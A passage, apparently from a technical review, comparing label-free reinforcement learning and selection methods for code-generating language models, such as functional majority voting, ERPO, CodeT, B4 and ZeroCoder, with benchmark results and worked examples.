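| Pointwise target | 0 | 5 | 6 | |

The pointwise target is correct on all three inputs, although no single program is. FMV has a tie between A and D, and either choice gives a wrong target.

In training, a program earns a reward of 1 if it matches the target on every input and 0 otherwise. If A's outputs are the target, A has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three programs each have −0.58, so training moves the model towards A, a wrong program. With the pointwise target, all four programs earn 0, so the model doesn't change.

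Apart from ties, the two targets differ only when no sampled program gives the most common output on every input. A program's FMV score is the sum, over all inputs, of the number of other programs with the same output, so a program that always gives the most common output has the highest possible score and FMV picks it. When there is no such program, no sample earns a reward under the pointwise target, so pointwise FMV is in effect ordinary FMV that skips those problems.

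### Choosing one program out of 64

Launer and colleagues first tested FMV as a way to choose among 64 samples on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. They compared it with semantic voting and with GenCluster, a more compute-intensive method from *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025).

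GenCluster also runs programs, but a language model makes the final choice. The model writes programs that generate test inputs and others that check whether an input is valid. GenCluster keeps an input if at least 75% of the checkers accept it, then groups programs whose outputs match exactly into clusters. One program from each cluster enters a tournament, in which the model compares two programs at a time and picks the better one. GenCluster ranks the clusters by number of wins.

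For the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model, a single sample was correct 37.7% of the time. Semantic voting raised this to 48.1% and GenCluster to 52.7%. FMV beat semantic voting on every model and performed about as well as GenCluster or better, without extra calls to a language model.

For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 30.8% for a single sample to 41.2% with FMV. At least one of the 64 programs was correct on 48.9% of the problems, the most any selection method could have achieved. FMV therefore gained 10.4 of the 18.1 points available.

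These results depend on unusually good inputs. To separate the quality of the vote from that of the inputs, Launer and colleagues used the benchmark's own test inputs, without the expected outputs. Any program that would fail grading therefore differs from a correct one on at least one input used in the vote. Someone with only a problem statement wouldn't have these inputs. The benchmark also has about 40 inputs per problem on a hard subset, whereas Xu and colleagues had the model write ten.

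### When the correct programs are outvoted

The vote did much worse on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Samadi and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to sample 5,000 programs for each part of each problem. They submitted up to 50 per problem, the contest's limit. The table shows the scores, out of 600, for different ways of ordering the submissions.

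| Order of submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | 300.10 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Clusters with the most common outputs first | 314.22 |
| GenCluster's tournament | 446.75 |

The third method counts votes for each output separately, much as FMV does, but was only 14 points better than a random choice. The tournament scored high enough for a gold medal, but its comparisons used 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing the programs did. Samadi and colleagues attribute the vote's failure to the difficulty of the problems, since a majority can't help much when the model rarely writes a correct program. Adding test inputs made the clusters purer but also smaller and more numerous, so the best ones were harder to find.

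In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct programs form the largest cluster on LiveCodeBench problems. They drew 512 programs per problem from Qwen3-8B and kept the 28 problems that the model solved at least once but in fewer than 70% of its attempts. Correct programs formed the largest cluster on only ten of these problems.

The model was also most accurate on those ten problems, solving each in at least 42.6% of its attempts. It solved none of the other 18 in more than 29.7%. On nine of the 18, between 11% and 30% of the programs were correct, but a wrong cluster was larger each time. If wrong programs had scattered as widely as the wrong answers on AIME did, correct programs would often have won the vote with shares of that size. The larger wrong clusters are therefore direct evidence that the model's programs share errors.

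FMV worked well when the correct cluster was the largest. Its accuracy dropped sharply when that cluster was the second largest, and it could not find the correct solution when the cluster ranked third or lower.

Drawing more samples makes such a failure more likely. Under Wang and colleagues' bound for questions with two possible answers, if 40% of the model's samples are correct, the vote is wrong at least 47% of the time with 32 samples and at least 92% of the time with 128.

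### Training on the vote

Launer and colleagues then used FMV in place of the answer vote in TTRL, the majority-vote training method of Zuo and colleagues. They split LiveCodeBench version 6 into two random halves and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on one of them. Single-sample accuracy, averaged over 64 samples, rose on both halves:

| Target | Training half | Held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.8% | 31.6% |
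| FMV | 36.9% | 34.3% |
| Pointwise FMV | 36.6% | 34.5% |

The two targets gave almost the same results, as expected if they usually coincide. If the gain on held-out problems is real, training did more than fit the model to the problems it was trained on. However, the gain is 2.9 points, which is smaller than the standard error of either figure (3.1 and 3.2 points). Those errors largely reflect differences in difficulty between problems. Both models attempted the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison would be more precise, but Launer and colleagues don't report one.

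They also report results for training on the full benchmark. Here the best-of-64 score is the share of problems with at least one correct sample out of 64.

| Target | Samples per vote | Single sample | FMV on 64 samples | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 30.8% | 41.2% | 48.9% |
| FMV | 32 | 34.4% | 38.9% | 44.2% |
| Pointwise FMV | 32 | 36.6% | 40.5% | 46.6% |
| FMV | 128 | 36.9% | 40.5% | 45.0% |
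| Pointwise FMV | 128 | 36.8% | 38.9% | 46.6% |

Single-sample accuracy improved in all four runs, while the other two measures fell. Launer and colleagues conclude that training moves the benefit of voting into single samples and does not raise the model's ceiling. The best trained model reached a single-sample accuracy of 36.9%, a gain of about 60% of what voting adds to the untrained model. Voting on the trained model's samples added less than it did before training and never reached the untrained model's voting accuracy of 41.2%.

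Anyone who can generate 64 samples per problem, and has inputs to run them on, would therefore do slightly better with the untrained model and a vote. Training is useful when there is time for only one sample. On the AMC mathematics problems, by contrast, single answers from the TTRL-trained model were much more accurate than the untrained model's vote.

The fall in the best-of-64 score amounts to only a few problems. The percentages fit a benchmark of 131 problems, the number Yoshiyama and colleagues give for version 6. If the benchmark has that many problems, the original model solved 64 at least once, and the trained models solved between 58 and 61. The standard errors for the trained models are about 4 points, so no single run is convincing evidence of a fall. The score fell in all four runs, but they started from the same model and used the same problems, so they are not independent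 confirmations.

Three of the published single-sample results for the full benchmark are identical, including their standard errors, to results for the training half, so one set may be mislabelled. Launer and colleagues also trained each model until its performance on a validation set stopped improving. Measuring that performance takes trusted tests, so the procedure required labels even though the rewards did not.

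### Why the ceiling fell

Launer and colleagues blame shared wrong answers. They report that their models often agreed on incorrect programs, which then earned rewards and became more likely. In mathematics, the harm from a wrong label is limited by "lucky hits", wrong answers that differ from the label and so correctly earn no reward. Launer and colleagues say these are rare when models share the same wrong answer.

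The paper doesn't report how many of the rewards were false, but its other results allow a partial estimate. Voting and grading used the same inputs, so a program that matches the target is correct exactly when the target is correct. FMV's accuracy of 41.2% is therefore also an estimate of label accuracy at the start of training, though only an approximate one because training used a higher temperature. By this estimate, every program that earned a reward on the other 59% of problems was wrong.

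Label accuracy was even lower on AIME, yet most of the rewards there were right, so wrong labels alone can't explain why training on code went worse. The important number is how many programs match a wrong target, and it is missing. Yoshiyama and colleagues found large wrong clusters on the same benchmark, which suggests that the number is high, although they used a different Qwen3 model and chose hard problems.

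Many of the false rewards must have come from problems the model could not solve. On 51% of the benchmark problems, none of the 64 programs was correct. True labels would leave the model unchanged on these problems, but FMV still picks a winner as long as one program runs. Pointwise FMV skips some of these problems, which might explain its slightly higher best-of-64 scores, though the differences are well within the margin of error.

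Shared errors may not be the only cause, because training can make samples more alike even when the rewards are more trustworthy. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards from public tests, single-sample accuracy rose from 26.0% to 32.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples fell from 40.1% to 36.6%. The comparison is imperfect because public tests miss some errors. Launer and colleagues did not include a run with rewards from the full set of trusted tests, which would show how much of the fall in their results comes from the vote.

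The benchmark's inputs probably made the rewards better than they would be in practice. When Xu and colleagues rewarded agreement on inputs the model had written itself, Qwen3-4B's single-sample accuracy rose only from 26.0% to 27.8%, and its pass@16 fell from 34.4% to 30.9%. Their reward also differed from FMV's, because it gave partial credit for matching on some of the inputs. The pattern was still the same as with FMV, with a smaller gain in single-sample accuracy and a similar loss of rarer solutions.

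## Penalising disagreement instead of rewarding agreement

Most programs with a low consensus score are wrong, while programs with a perfect score are right only about half the time. Training can use this difference by penalising low-scoring programs without rewarding high-scoring ones.

Similar ideas appeared earlier in work on mathematics. When even the most common answer to a question gets few votes, *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives every sample the same negative advantage, so training moves the model away from all of them. In *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), Yan, Liang and colleagues argue that on hard questions wrong answers are easier to recognise than the right one. They also point out that GRPO magnifies weak votes. If a fraction f of the samples match the winning answer, each matching sample has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), which grows as f shrinks.

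Their method therefore rewards the winning answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It penalises an answer with less than 12.5% of the votes, provided the model was at least as uncertain as usual while writing it. With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 26.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% for TTRL. With 64 samples, which make the vote more stable, the gap narrowed to 3.8 points.

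### How ERPO works

Xu and colleagues designed a method of this kind for code and named it ERPO, short for entropy-regularized rank-masked policy optimization. It needs only the problem statements:

1. Before training, the model writes ten probe inputs for each problem. Training uses the same probes throughout.
2. At each training step, the model writes 16 programs for each of 16 problems.
3. A sandbox runs the programs on the probes and on the example inputs in the problem statement, which gives each program a consensus score.
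4. GRPO's formula turns the 16 scores for a problem into advantages.
5. A mask removes the top half of each group from the update.
6. The model learns from the other half, most of which have negative advantages. An extra penalty applies if the model's output has become too random.

For each new probe, the model must name something the earlier ones don't cover, such as a different size, range or pattern, and check the new input against the problem's format and limits. It must then compare the new input with every earlier one, using specific values.

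The mask changes each advantage Aᵢ to

Ãᵢ = Aᵢ × 1[rank(i) > ⌈G/2⌉]

Here G is the number of programs in the group, rank 1 is the program with the highest advantage, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The term 1[…] is 0 for the top half and 1 for the rest. The mask limits how strongly training can reinforce a wrong answer that many programs share.

The table shows what happens to a group of eight programs with an average score of 0.725.

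| Program | Consensus score | Advantage | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +0.83 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | +0.83 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | +0.83 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +0.53 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| 6 | 0.6 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 7 | 0.3 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 8 | 0.1 | −1.89 | −1.89 |

Programs 4 and 5 have the same score, but the mask removes only one of them, and Xu and colleagues give no rule for breaking such ties. Whichever program remains has an above-average score, so training makes it more likely. Some positive advantages remain after masking whenever more than half of the group scores above average, which can easily happen when most programs agree. The remaining advantages still have a negative sum, because the advantages in the full group sum to zero and the mask removes the highest ones.

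The mask does not protect correct programs that lose the vote. In the earlier largest-sum example, where 12 buggy programs outvote four correct ones, the mask removes eight of the buggy programs, but the other four keep their positive advantage and the correct programs keep their full penalty. Yan and colleagues' method exempts rare answers from the penalty if the model gives them with confidence, but ERPO does not.

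### The entropy ceiling

ERPO's other component is a penalty on high entropy:

L = λ × max(0, H − H_ceil)²

H is the model's average entropy, and Xu and colleagues set both λ and the ceiling, H_ceil, to 0.5. The penalty is zero up to the ceiling and then grows with the square of the excess. It is 0.005 at an entropy of 0.6 and 0.125 at an entropy of 1.0.

Without a ceiling, repeated penalties can make a model's text more and more random. Each penalty takes probability away from the tokens the model chose and gives it to others. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that penalising likely tokens in wrong answers tends to raise entropy, while penalising unlikely ones lowers it. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with penalties alone. Its reward fluctuated without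 steady progress, and the model ended up writing garbled characters.

*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary training with verifiable rewards. Across its models and datasets, collapses in reward came with rising entropy, and blocking the updates that raised entropy made training more stable. Confidence rewards on code instead drove entropy close to zero, which a ceiling on entropy would not prevent.

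### Four rewards compared

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 150 steps on LiveCodeBench problems without their tests, then used the hidden tests to measure accuracy on the same problems. They also tested the trained models on three other sets of contest problems (CodeContests, CodeForces and TACO) without further training. They ran the models in non-thinking mode, which skips the long reasoning that Qwen3 models can write before an answer.

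They compared ERPO with three other forms of training:

- **Direct consensus** uses the consensus score as an ordinary GRPO reward.
- **Penalties only** penalises programs that score below 0.5 and ignores the rest, with no entropy ceiling.
- **Public tests** gives a reward of 1 to programs that pass all the public tests, whose outputs are known to be correct, and 0 to the others.

The table gives Qwen3-4B's results as percentages. The transfer columns are averages over the three other benchmarks, and the pass@256 figures come from a separate round of sampling.

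| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | Transfer pass@1 | Transfer pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 34.4 | 40.1 | 13.8 | 25.7 |
| Direct consensus | 27.8 | 30.9 | 31.9 | 13.3 | 22.1 |
| Penalties only | 25.7 | 39.4 | 47.9 | 14.9 | 33.2 |
| Public tests | 33.8 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
| ERPO | 36.7 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 25.4 | 39.3 |

Direct consensus training slightly improved single-sample accuracy but lost rarer correct solutions, and penalties alone had nearly the opposite effect. Penalties alone also made training unstable. In the Qwen3-8B run, entropy grew out of control after step 50 and accuracy collapsed. For collapsed runs, Xu and colleagues report results from the last checkpoint before the collapse.

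ERPO was the only method that substantially raised both pass@1 and pass@16. After training, Qwen3-4B's pass@1 was higher than the untrained model's pass@16. Qwen3-8B improved by similar amounts, from 25.6% to 35.1% on pass@1 and from 34.6% to 50.9% on pass@16.

Xu and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-4B experiment three times and got consistent results. ERPO averaged 36.6% on pass@1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, compared with 33.5% for public tests. On pass@16, the averages were 47.0% and 35.6%. Chance differences between runs are therefore unlikely to explain ERPO's advantage. However, both models come from the same family.

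The gains on other benchmarks are more surprising. Single-sample accuracy rose from 25.1% to 42.1% on CodeContests, from 9.8% to 20.7% on CodeForces and from 6.4% to 13.3% on TACO. The 17-point gain on CodeContests is larger than the gain on the training problems, so ERPO must have changed how the model approaches contest problems in general.

ERPO also helped on tasks outside programming contests. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries, and on DS-1000, a set of data science problems. On BigCodeBench, pass@1 rose by 3.7 points and pass@16 by 12.4. On DS-1000, pass@1 rose by 4.7 points and pass@16 by 15.7.

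### Which settings matter

The size of the mask made little difference over a wide range. For Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench, pass@1 was 36.9% when the mask removed the top quarter of each group, 36.7% with the top half and 36.4% with the top three-quarters. It fell to 29.8% when the mask removed only the top tenth, which leaves most of the positive advantages in place. That run also had the entropy ceiling, so the ceiling alone can't explain ERPO's gains.

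The number of probes mattered even less, with a pass@1 of 35.8% for five generated probes, 36.7% for ten and 36.5% for twenty.

Xu and colleagues tested ceilings of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 on Qwen3-8B. All three improved pass@1 and pass@16, but 0.2 slowed training, and with 1.0 the model improved quickly and then got worse. They chose 0.5 because it gave the best balance. They compared the ceilings by accuracy on hidden tests, so the choice relied partly on trusted answers, although the rewards did not use any. The same value worked on the other benchmarks without further tuning.

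### Why penalties can raise accuracy

A penalty discourages an answer without specifying a better one. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, explain how this can still make correct answers more likely. Suppose a model writing a comparison in a program gives "<" a probability of 0.6, the correct "<=" 0.3, and a third option 0.1. It writes "<", the program fails, and training penalises that choice.

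Let π(y) be the probability of the chosen token and π(v) that of another token. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the penalty changes the tokens' logits, the scores behind the probabilities, in proportion to

- −π(y) × (1 − π(y)) for the chosen token
- +π(v) × π(y) for each other token

The changes are therefore −0.24 for "<", +0.18 for "<=" and +0.06 for the third option. The correct token, "<=", gains most because the model already gave it more probability than the third option. (In GRPO and ERPO the shared factor π(y) drops out, but the alternatives gain in the same proportions.) If the model had given "<=" almost no probability, the penalty would barely have raised it.

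Rewarding the model for choosing a correct token, by contrast, raises that token's logit and lowers all the others, including those that would have led to other correct solutions. Repeated rewards therefore reduce the variety of the model's solutions.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems with true answers. They used only the correct responses in one run and only the incorrect ones in another. The table gives the results on the MATH test set.

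| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Penalties alone produced nearly all of GRPO's gain in single-sample accuracy without any loss at 256 samples. But the labels in this experiment were true, so every penalty fell on a wrong answer, and penalties stopped once the model no longer made mistakes on a problem. ERPO instead keeps penalising the lowest-scoring programs until all the programs in a group have the same score.

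True labels may matter less on hard problems. If none of the 16 programs is correct, any reward is a mistake, but a penalty can only fall on a wrong program. Before training, Qwen3-4B failed all 16 attempts on about 66% of the LiveCodeBench problems. On these problems, direct consensus training reinforces wrong programs unless the scores are equal, while ERPO mostly penalises those programs.

### Bringing out ability the model already has

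Penalties shift probability towards the model's own alternatives, so they work best when the model already has the necessary skills. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with penalties alone. On MATH-500, where the model was already fairly strong, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 68.7%, close to the 71.0% from full training. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, accuracy stayed at 1.5%, although rewards alone raised it to 24.8% and full training to 42.6%.

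Even in mathematics, the benefit depends on the model. Tang and colleagues found that penalties alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but harmed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning from a larger model.

Qwen3 in non-thinking mode is an especially favourable case. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-4B scores 54.2% on version 5 of LiveCodeBench in thinking mode and 21.3% in non-thinking mode. The same parameters produce both scores, so the model has much ability that it doesn't normally use in non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues showed that penalties can bring out such ability in mathematics. Trained with penalties alone, Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode reached 94.0% on MATH, close to its 94.5% in thinking mode.

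Tang and colleagues found that penalties lead to longer responses, so ERPO's models may have learned to reason for longer before writing a program. That would help on any contest problem and could explain why the gains carried over so well. Response lengths would be an easy way to check this, but Xu and colleagues don't report them.

They also don't report a run of ERPO with random scores. Qwen models can improve with random rewards, and about three-quarters of Qwen3-4B's programs were wrong before training, so even random penalties would usually fall on wrong programs. Without this control, we can't tell how much of ERPO's gain depends on the consensus score.

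### Did agreement really beat true tests?

ERPO outperformed training on public tests, even though the expected outputs in those tests are correct and the consensus score is often wrong. But the public-test run also used ordinary GRPO, without a mask or entropy ceiling, and its entropy fell quickly. Comparing the two reward signals alone would require a public-test run with the same mask and ceiling, which Xu and colleagues did not include.

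Their results on CodeContests suggest that the update rule accounts for much of the difference. When they trained Qwen3-4B on that benchmark instead of LiveCodeBench, pass@1 rose to 40.1% with public tests and 41.6% with ERPO. In a separate round with 256 samples per problem, public tests scored slightly higher, 42.2% to 41.5%. ERPO's clear advantage was in pass@16, at 57.6% to 44.1%. Zhu and colleagues found that GRPO also reduced variety in mathematics, where every label was true, so the low pass@16 doesn't show that public tests are a poor signal.

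The public-test reward gives no update when all 16 programs fail, whereas the consensus score can still rank them. Public tests also miss some errors.

More thorough tests can produce larger gains. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a GRPO run on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, with rewards from a random half of each problem's tests. Qwen3-8B rose from 27.9% to 41.2%, above ERPO's 35.1% for the same model, although the two sets of problems probably differ. Self-distillation, a different update rule, reached 48.8% with the same tests. It trains the model to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing a successful program and any error messages.

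However, high scores on the training problems don't guarantee progress on new ones. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) split LiveCodeBench into separate training and test problems. After 200 steps of GRPO using half of the tests, Qwen3-8B solved 46.2% of the training problems when graded on the withheld tests. Its score on new problems rose by only 3.7 points, while self-distillation lowered the score by 2.5.

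By this standard, ERPO's average transfer gain of 11.6 points for Qwen3-4B is unusually large. It fits better with ERPO bringing out a general ability than with the model learning solutions to particular problems.

### Two results from rewarding agreement

Direct consensus training raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 by only 1.8 points. When Launer and colleagues trained with Functional Majority Voting (FMV), their model gained about 6 points. The experiments differ in many ways:

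| | FMV training | Direct consensus training |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The benchmark's own test inputs | Ten written by the model, plus the examples in the problem |
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode |
| Reward | 1 for matching the target on every input, otherwise 0 | Share of inputs on which the output is among the most common |
| Programs per vote | 32 or 128 | 16 |
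| After a crash | The program is out of the vote | The program loses credit for that input only |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | None | Small |
| End of training | When validation accuracy stopped improving | After 150 steps |

The difference in inputs is probably important, since the benchmark's own inputs expose errors that the model's probes can miss. Generating twenty probes instead of ten had little effect on ERPO, but that experiment only added inputs of the same kind.

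The form of the reward may matter too. Suppose four programs score 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the most common outputs are all correct. The second program is wrong on one input in ten, so it would fail a full test suite. Direct consensus training still gives it an advantage of +0.78, because its score is above average. FMV's all-or-nothing reward goes only to the first program, so the second gets an advantage of −0.58.

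The models also differed in ability before this training. Launer and colleagues' model solved 48.9% of its problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 37.3% for Xu and colleagues' Qwen3-4B. A model that finds more correct solutions gives the vote more chances to pick one. Part of this gap may come from differences in the problems, since the reported percentages are consistent with a set of 131 problems for Launer and colleagues and 175 for Xu and colleagues.

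The different stopping rules probably explain less. In Xu and colleagues' Qwen3-8B run, direct consensus training did not improve pass@1 and steadily reduced pass@16, so stopping earlier would mainly have limited the losses. Neither paper varies these factors separately. Running direct consensus training with the benchmark's own inputs, and everything else unchanged, would show how much of the gap comes from the probes.

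## Rewards from tests the model writes itself

A vote on program outputs needs only test inputs, not their correct outputs. If the model also predicts the correct output for an input, the pair forms a test, and training can reward programs that pass it. Working out the answer for one small input is often easier than writing a program that handles every input, so a few good tests can pick out a correct program that would lose the vote. But a predicted output can be wrong, and a wrong test fails every correct program. The same model writes both the programs and the tests, so if it misreads the problem in the same way each time, wrong programs pass.

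### The passing matrix

In the earlier task of finding the largest sum of an unbroken run of numbers, a common bug gives 0 for any list of negative numbers. Suppose a model writes five programs for this task. A and B are correct, and C, D and E contain the bug. The model also writes five tests:

| Test | Input | Expected output | A and B (correct) | C, D and E (bug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3 | Pass | Pass |
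| 2 | 4, −1, 2 | 5 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | −3, −1, −2 | −1 | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | −5 | −5 | Pass | Fail |
| 5 | −2, −4 | 0 | Fail | Pass |

Test 5 is wrong, because the largest sum for −2, −4 is −2.

*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) calls such a record a passing matrix. It has a row for each program and a column for each test, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The rows for A and B are 1 1 1 1 0, and those for C, D and E are 1 1 0 0 1. If every input has only one correct output, all correct programs have the same row, and that row also shows which tests are right, but it is difficult to find out which row it is.

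### Counting passed tests

MaxPass, the simplest rule, chooses the programs that pass the most tests. In the example it picks A and B, which pass four tests each, while no other program passes more than three. A vote on outputs would have picked the buggy programs, since three of the five programs print 0 for lists of negative numbers.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, work out when this rule is reliable. Let α be the share of generated tests that a correct program fails. Let δ be the share of tests that a correct program passes and a wrong one fails, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. Suppose there are N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests. If δ is larger than α, then

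P(MaxPass picks a wrong program) ≤ (N − 1) e^(−K(δ − α)²/2)

In the example, one test in five is wrong and two in five catch the bug, so α is 0.2 and δ is 0.4. More tests help, but the guarantee needs a lot of them. With 16 programs and a difference of 0.3 between δ and α, it takes 127 tests to bring the bound below 5%.

If the model usually predicts 0 for lists of negative numbers, buggy programs pass more tests on average than correct ones. Adding tests then makes a buggy program more likely to be chosen.

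### CodeT

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, also take into account how many programs behave alike. They group the programs that pass exactly the same tests and score each group by

number of programs × number of tests they pass

The extra factor can correct a mistake by MaxPass. On one HumanEval problem, 61 correct programs passed 218 generated tests, while 30 programs with a boundary error passed 226. MaxPass would choose a program with the error. CodeT would choose a correct one, because it gives the correct group 13,298 points (61 × 218) and the other group 6,780 (30 × 226).

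In the largest-sum example, CodeT picks a buggy program. The two correct programs pass four tests and score 2 × 4 = 8, while the three buggy ones pass three tests and score 3 × 3 = 9. CodeT relies on the assumption that wrong programs rarely pass the same set of tests by chance, which doesn't hold when they share a bug.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval problem. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, CodeT raised accuracy from 47.0% for a single sample to 65.8%. Clustering programs by their outputs alone, as AlphaCode did, reached 55.1%. On the contest problems of CodeContests, CodeT raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

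With a weaker Codex model, CodeT failed to rank a correct program first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, even though the samples included one. The researchers read these cases and concluded that in about 80% of them the model had misunderstood the problem. With CodeT, the score of InCoder-6B, a small open model, on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, rose from 34.4% with its own tests to 50.3% with tests from code-davinci-002, a better model.

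Agreement can also filter tests. The method in *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) discards generated tests that lack support from generated programs, without needing a reference solution. However, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that agreement alone can preserve a shared misunderstanding.

### B4

B4 turns the choice into a calculation of probabilities. Each group of programs with the same row becomes a hypothesis: these programs are correct, the tests they pass are right, and all the other programs and tests are wrong. The score measures how well the hypothesis explains the whole matrix:

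score = B(x₁, x₀) × B(y₁, y₀) × B(p₁, f₁) × B(p₀, f₀)

For whole numbers, the Beta function B(a, b) equals (a − 1)! (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!. Its arguments here are counts under the hypothesis, each with a prior value added:

- x₁ and x₀ count the correct and wrong programs.
- y₁ and y₀ count the right and wrong tests.
- p₁ and f₁ count the wrong programs' passes and failures on right tests.
- p₀ and f₀ count the wrong programs' passes and failures on wrong tests.

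The two prior values that matter most are β and α_xy. A large β, added to f₀, encodes the assumption that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. A large α_xy, added to x₁ and y₁, favours big groups that pass many tests. The other prior values are 1.

If C, D and E were correct, tests 3 and 4 would be wrong, and A and B would each have passed both of them, which makes four unlikely passes. If A and B are correct, only test 5 is wrong, and the other programs' passes on it make three. How much this difference counts depends on the priors:

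| Rule | A and B (correct) | C, D and E (bug) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPass | 4 | 3 | Correct |
| CodeT | 8 | 9 | Bug |
| B4, all prior values 1 | 1 | 46 | Bug |
| B4, β = 10,000 and α_xy = 1,000 | 33 | 1 | Correct |

(The B4 rows show the ratio between the two scores.)

A fourth copy of the buggy program would reverse the last result, with the same priors favouring the bug by about 350,000 to 1. B4 assumes that each wrong program passes or fails a test independently of the others, so it treats the four passes on test 5 as separate coincidences, although they all have the same cause. MaxPass would still choose correctly, because extra copies of a program don't change how many tests it passes.

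In experiments with five models and three benchmarks, B4 achieved a relative improvement over the strongest earlier rule of up to 12% on average, and up to 50% in the hardest cases, where few programs were correct. A more exact calculation is unlikely to add much. In *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, Cai (2026) calculated exactly which single program was most likely to be correct under B4's assumptions. At the default settings, this changed none of 2,421 choices. Any real improvement would have to come from different priors or better tests.

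### How ZeroCoder works

These rules choose among finished programs. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, use them to compute rewards. Different prompts make a single model act as a coder, which writes programs, or as a tester, which writes tests. Training improves it in both roles:

1. Before training, the model writes programs and tests for 5,000 problems from APPS, a collection of coding problems. A filter keeps only the problems whose passing matrix has a rank of at least 2.
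2. During training, the model writes eight programs and eight sets of tests for each problem.
3. A sandbox runs every program on every test.
4. A selector (MaxPass, CodeT or B4) picks a group of programs from the passing matrix.
5. Each selected program gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
6. Each test gets a reward based on one of the selected programs, drawn at random.
7. GRPO updates the model, alternating between the coder's rewards and the tester's.

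The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows you can choose so that none can be produced by adding and scaling the others. The largest-sum example has a rank of 2, so the filter would keep it. If all the programs pass the same tests, the rank is at most 1 and every program earns the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. The filter kept between 990 and 1,396 problems, depending on the model. It also discards some useful ones. If half the programs pass every test and the other half crash, the rank is only 1, because rows of zeros don't increase it.

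A stricter filter, which required a rank of 4, did worse. It left only between 217 and 428 problems, and Fan and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to them.

### Rewarding tests that catch altered programs

A tester that earned rewards only for agreement could write tests that every program passes. ZeroCoder therefore borrows an idea from software engineering called mutation testing. A tool makes copies of the selected program with one small change in each, such as "<" replaced by "<=". A good test should pass the selected program and fail many of the altered copies. The reward for a test is

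r = agreement + λ × mutation + format

Agreement is 1 if the selected program passes the test and 0 otherwise. Mutation is the share of altered copies that fail the test. Format is −1 if the test can't run and 0 otherwise. The weight λ rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during training, so that the tester first learns to write valid tests and then harder ones.

At the start of training, a test that passes every program earns 1, and a valid test that catches half of the altered copies earns 1.5. As printed, the formula would also give full mutation credit to a test that fails every program. The evaluation can't have counted such tests, because the published mutation scores are too low, so the training software may exclude them too.

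Both parts of the reward depend on the selected program being correct. If CodeT picks program C in the largest-sum example, test 5 earns the agreement reward and tests 3 and 4 don't. Training then makes the tester more likely to predict 0 for lists of negative numbers, and such tests give programs with the bug more support in the next matrix.

### Results without labels

Fan and colleagues trained three Qwen models. The table gives the results for the largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, as percentages. The code average covers six problem sets, with one greedy answer per problem. The other columns show how often the trained model's own tests for LiveCodeBench problems were right and what share of altered programs they caught.

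| Training | Code average | Tests that are right | Altered programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 84.4 | 6.2 |
| Coder only, fixed tests | 31.1 | 87.0 | 7.7 |
| Coder only, new tests at each step | 32.9 | 88.9 | 7.4 |
| ZeroCoder with MaxPass | 35.1 | 74.1 | 18.9 |
| ZeroCoder with CodeT | 36.3 | 91.3 | 15.2 |
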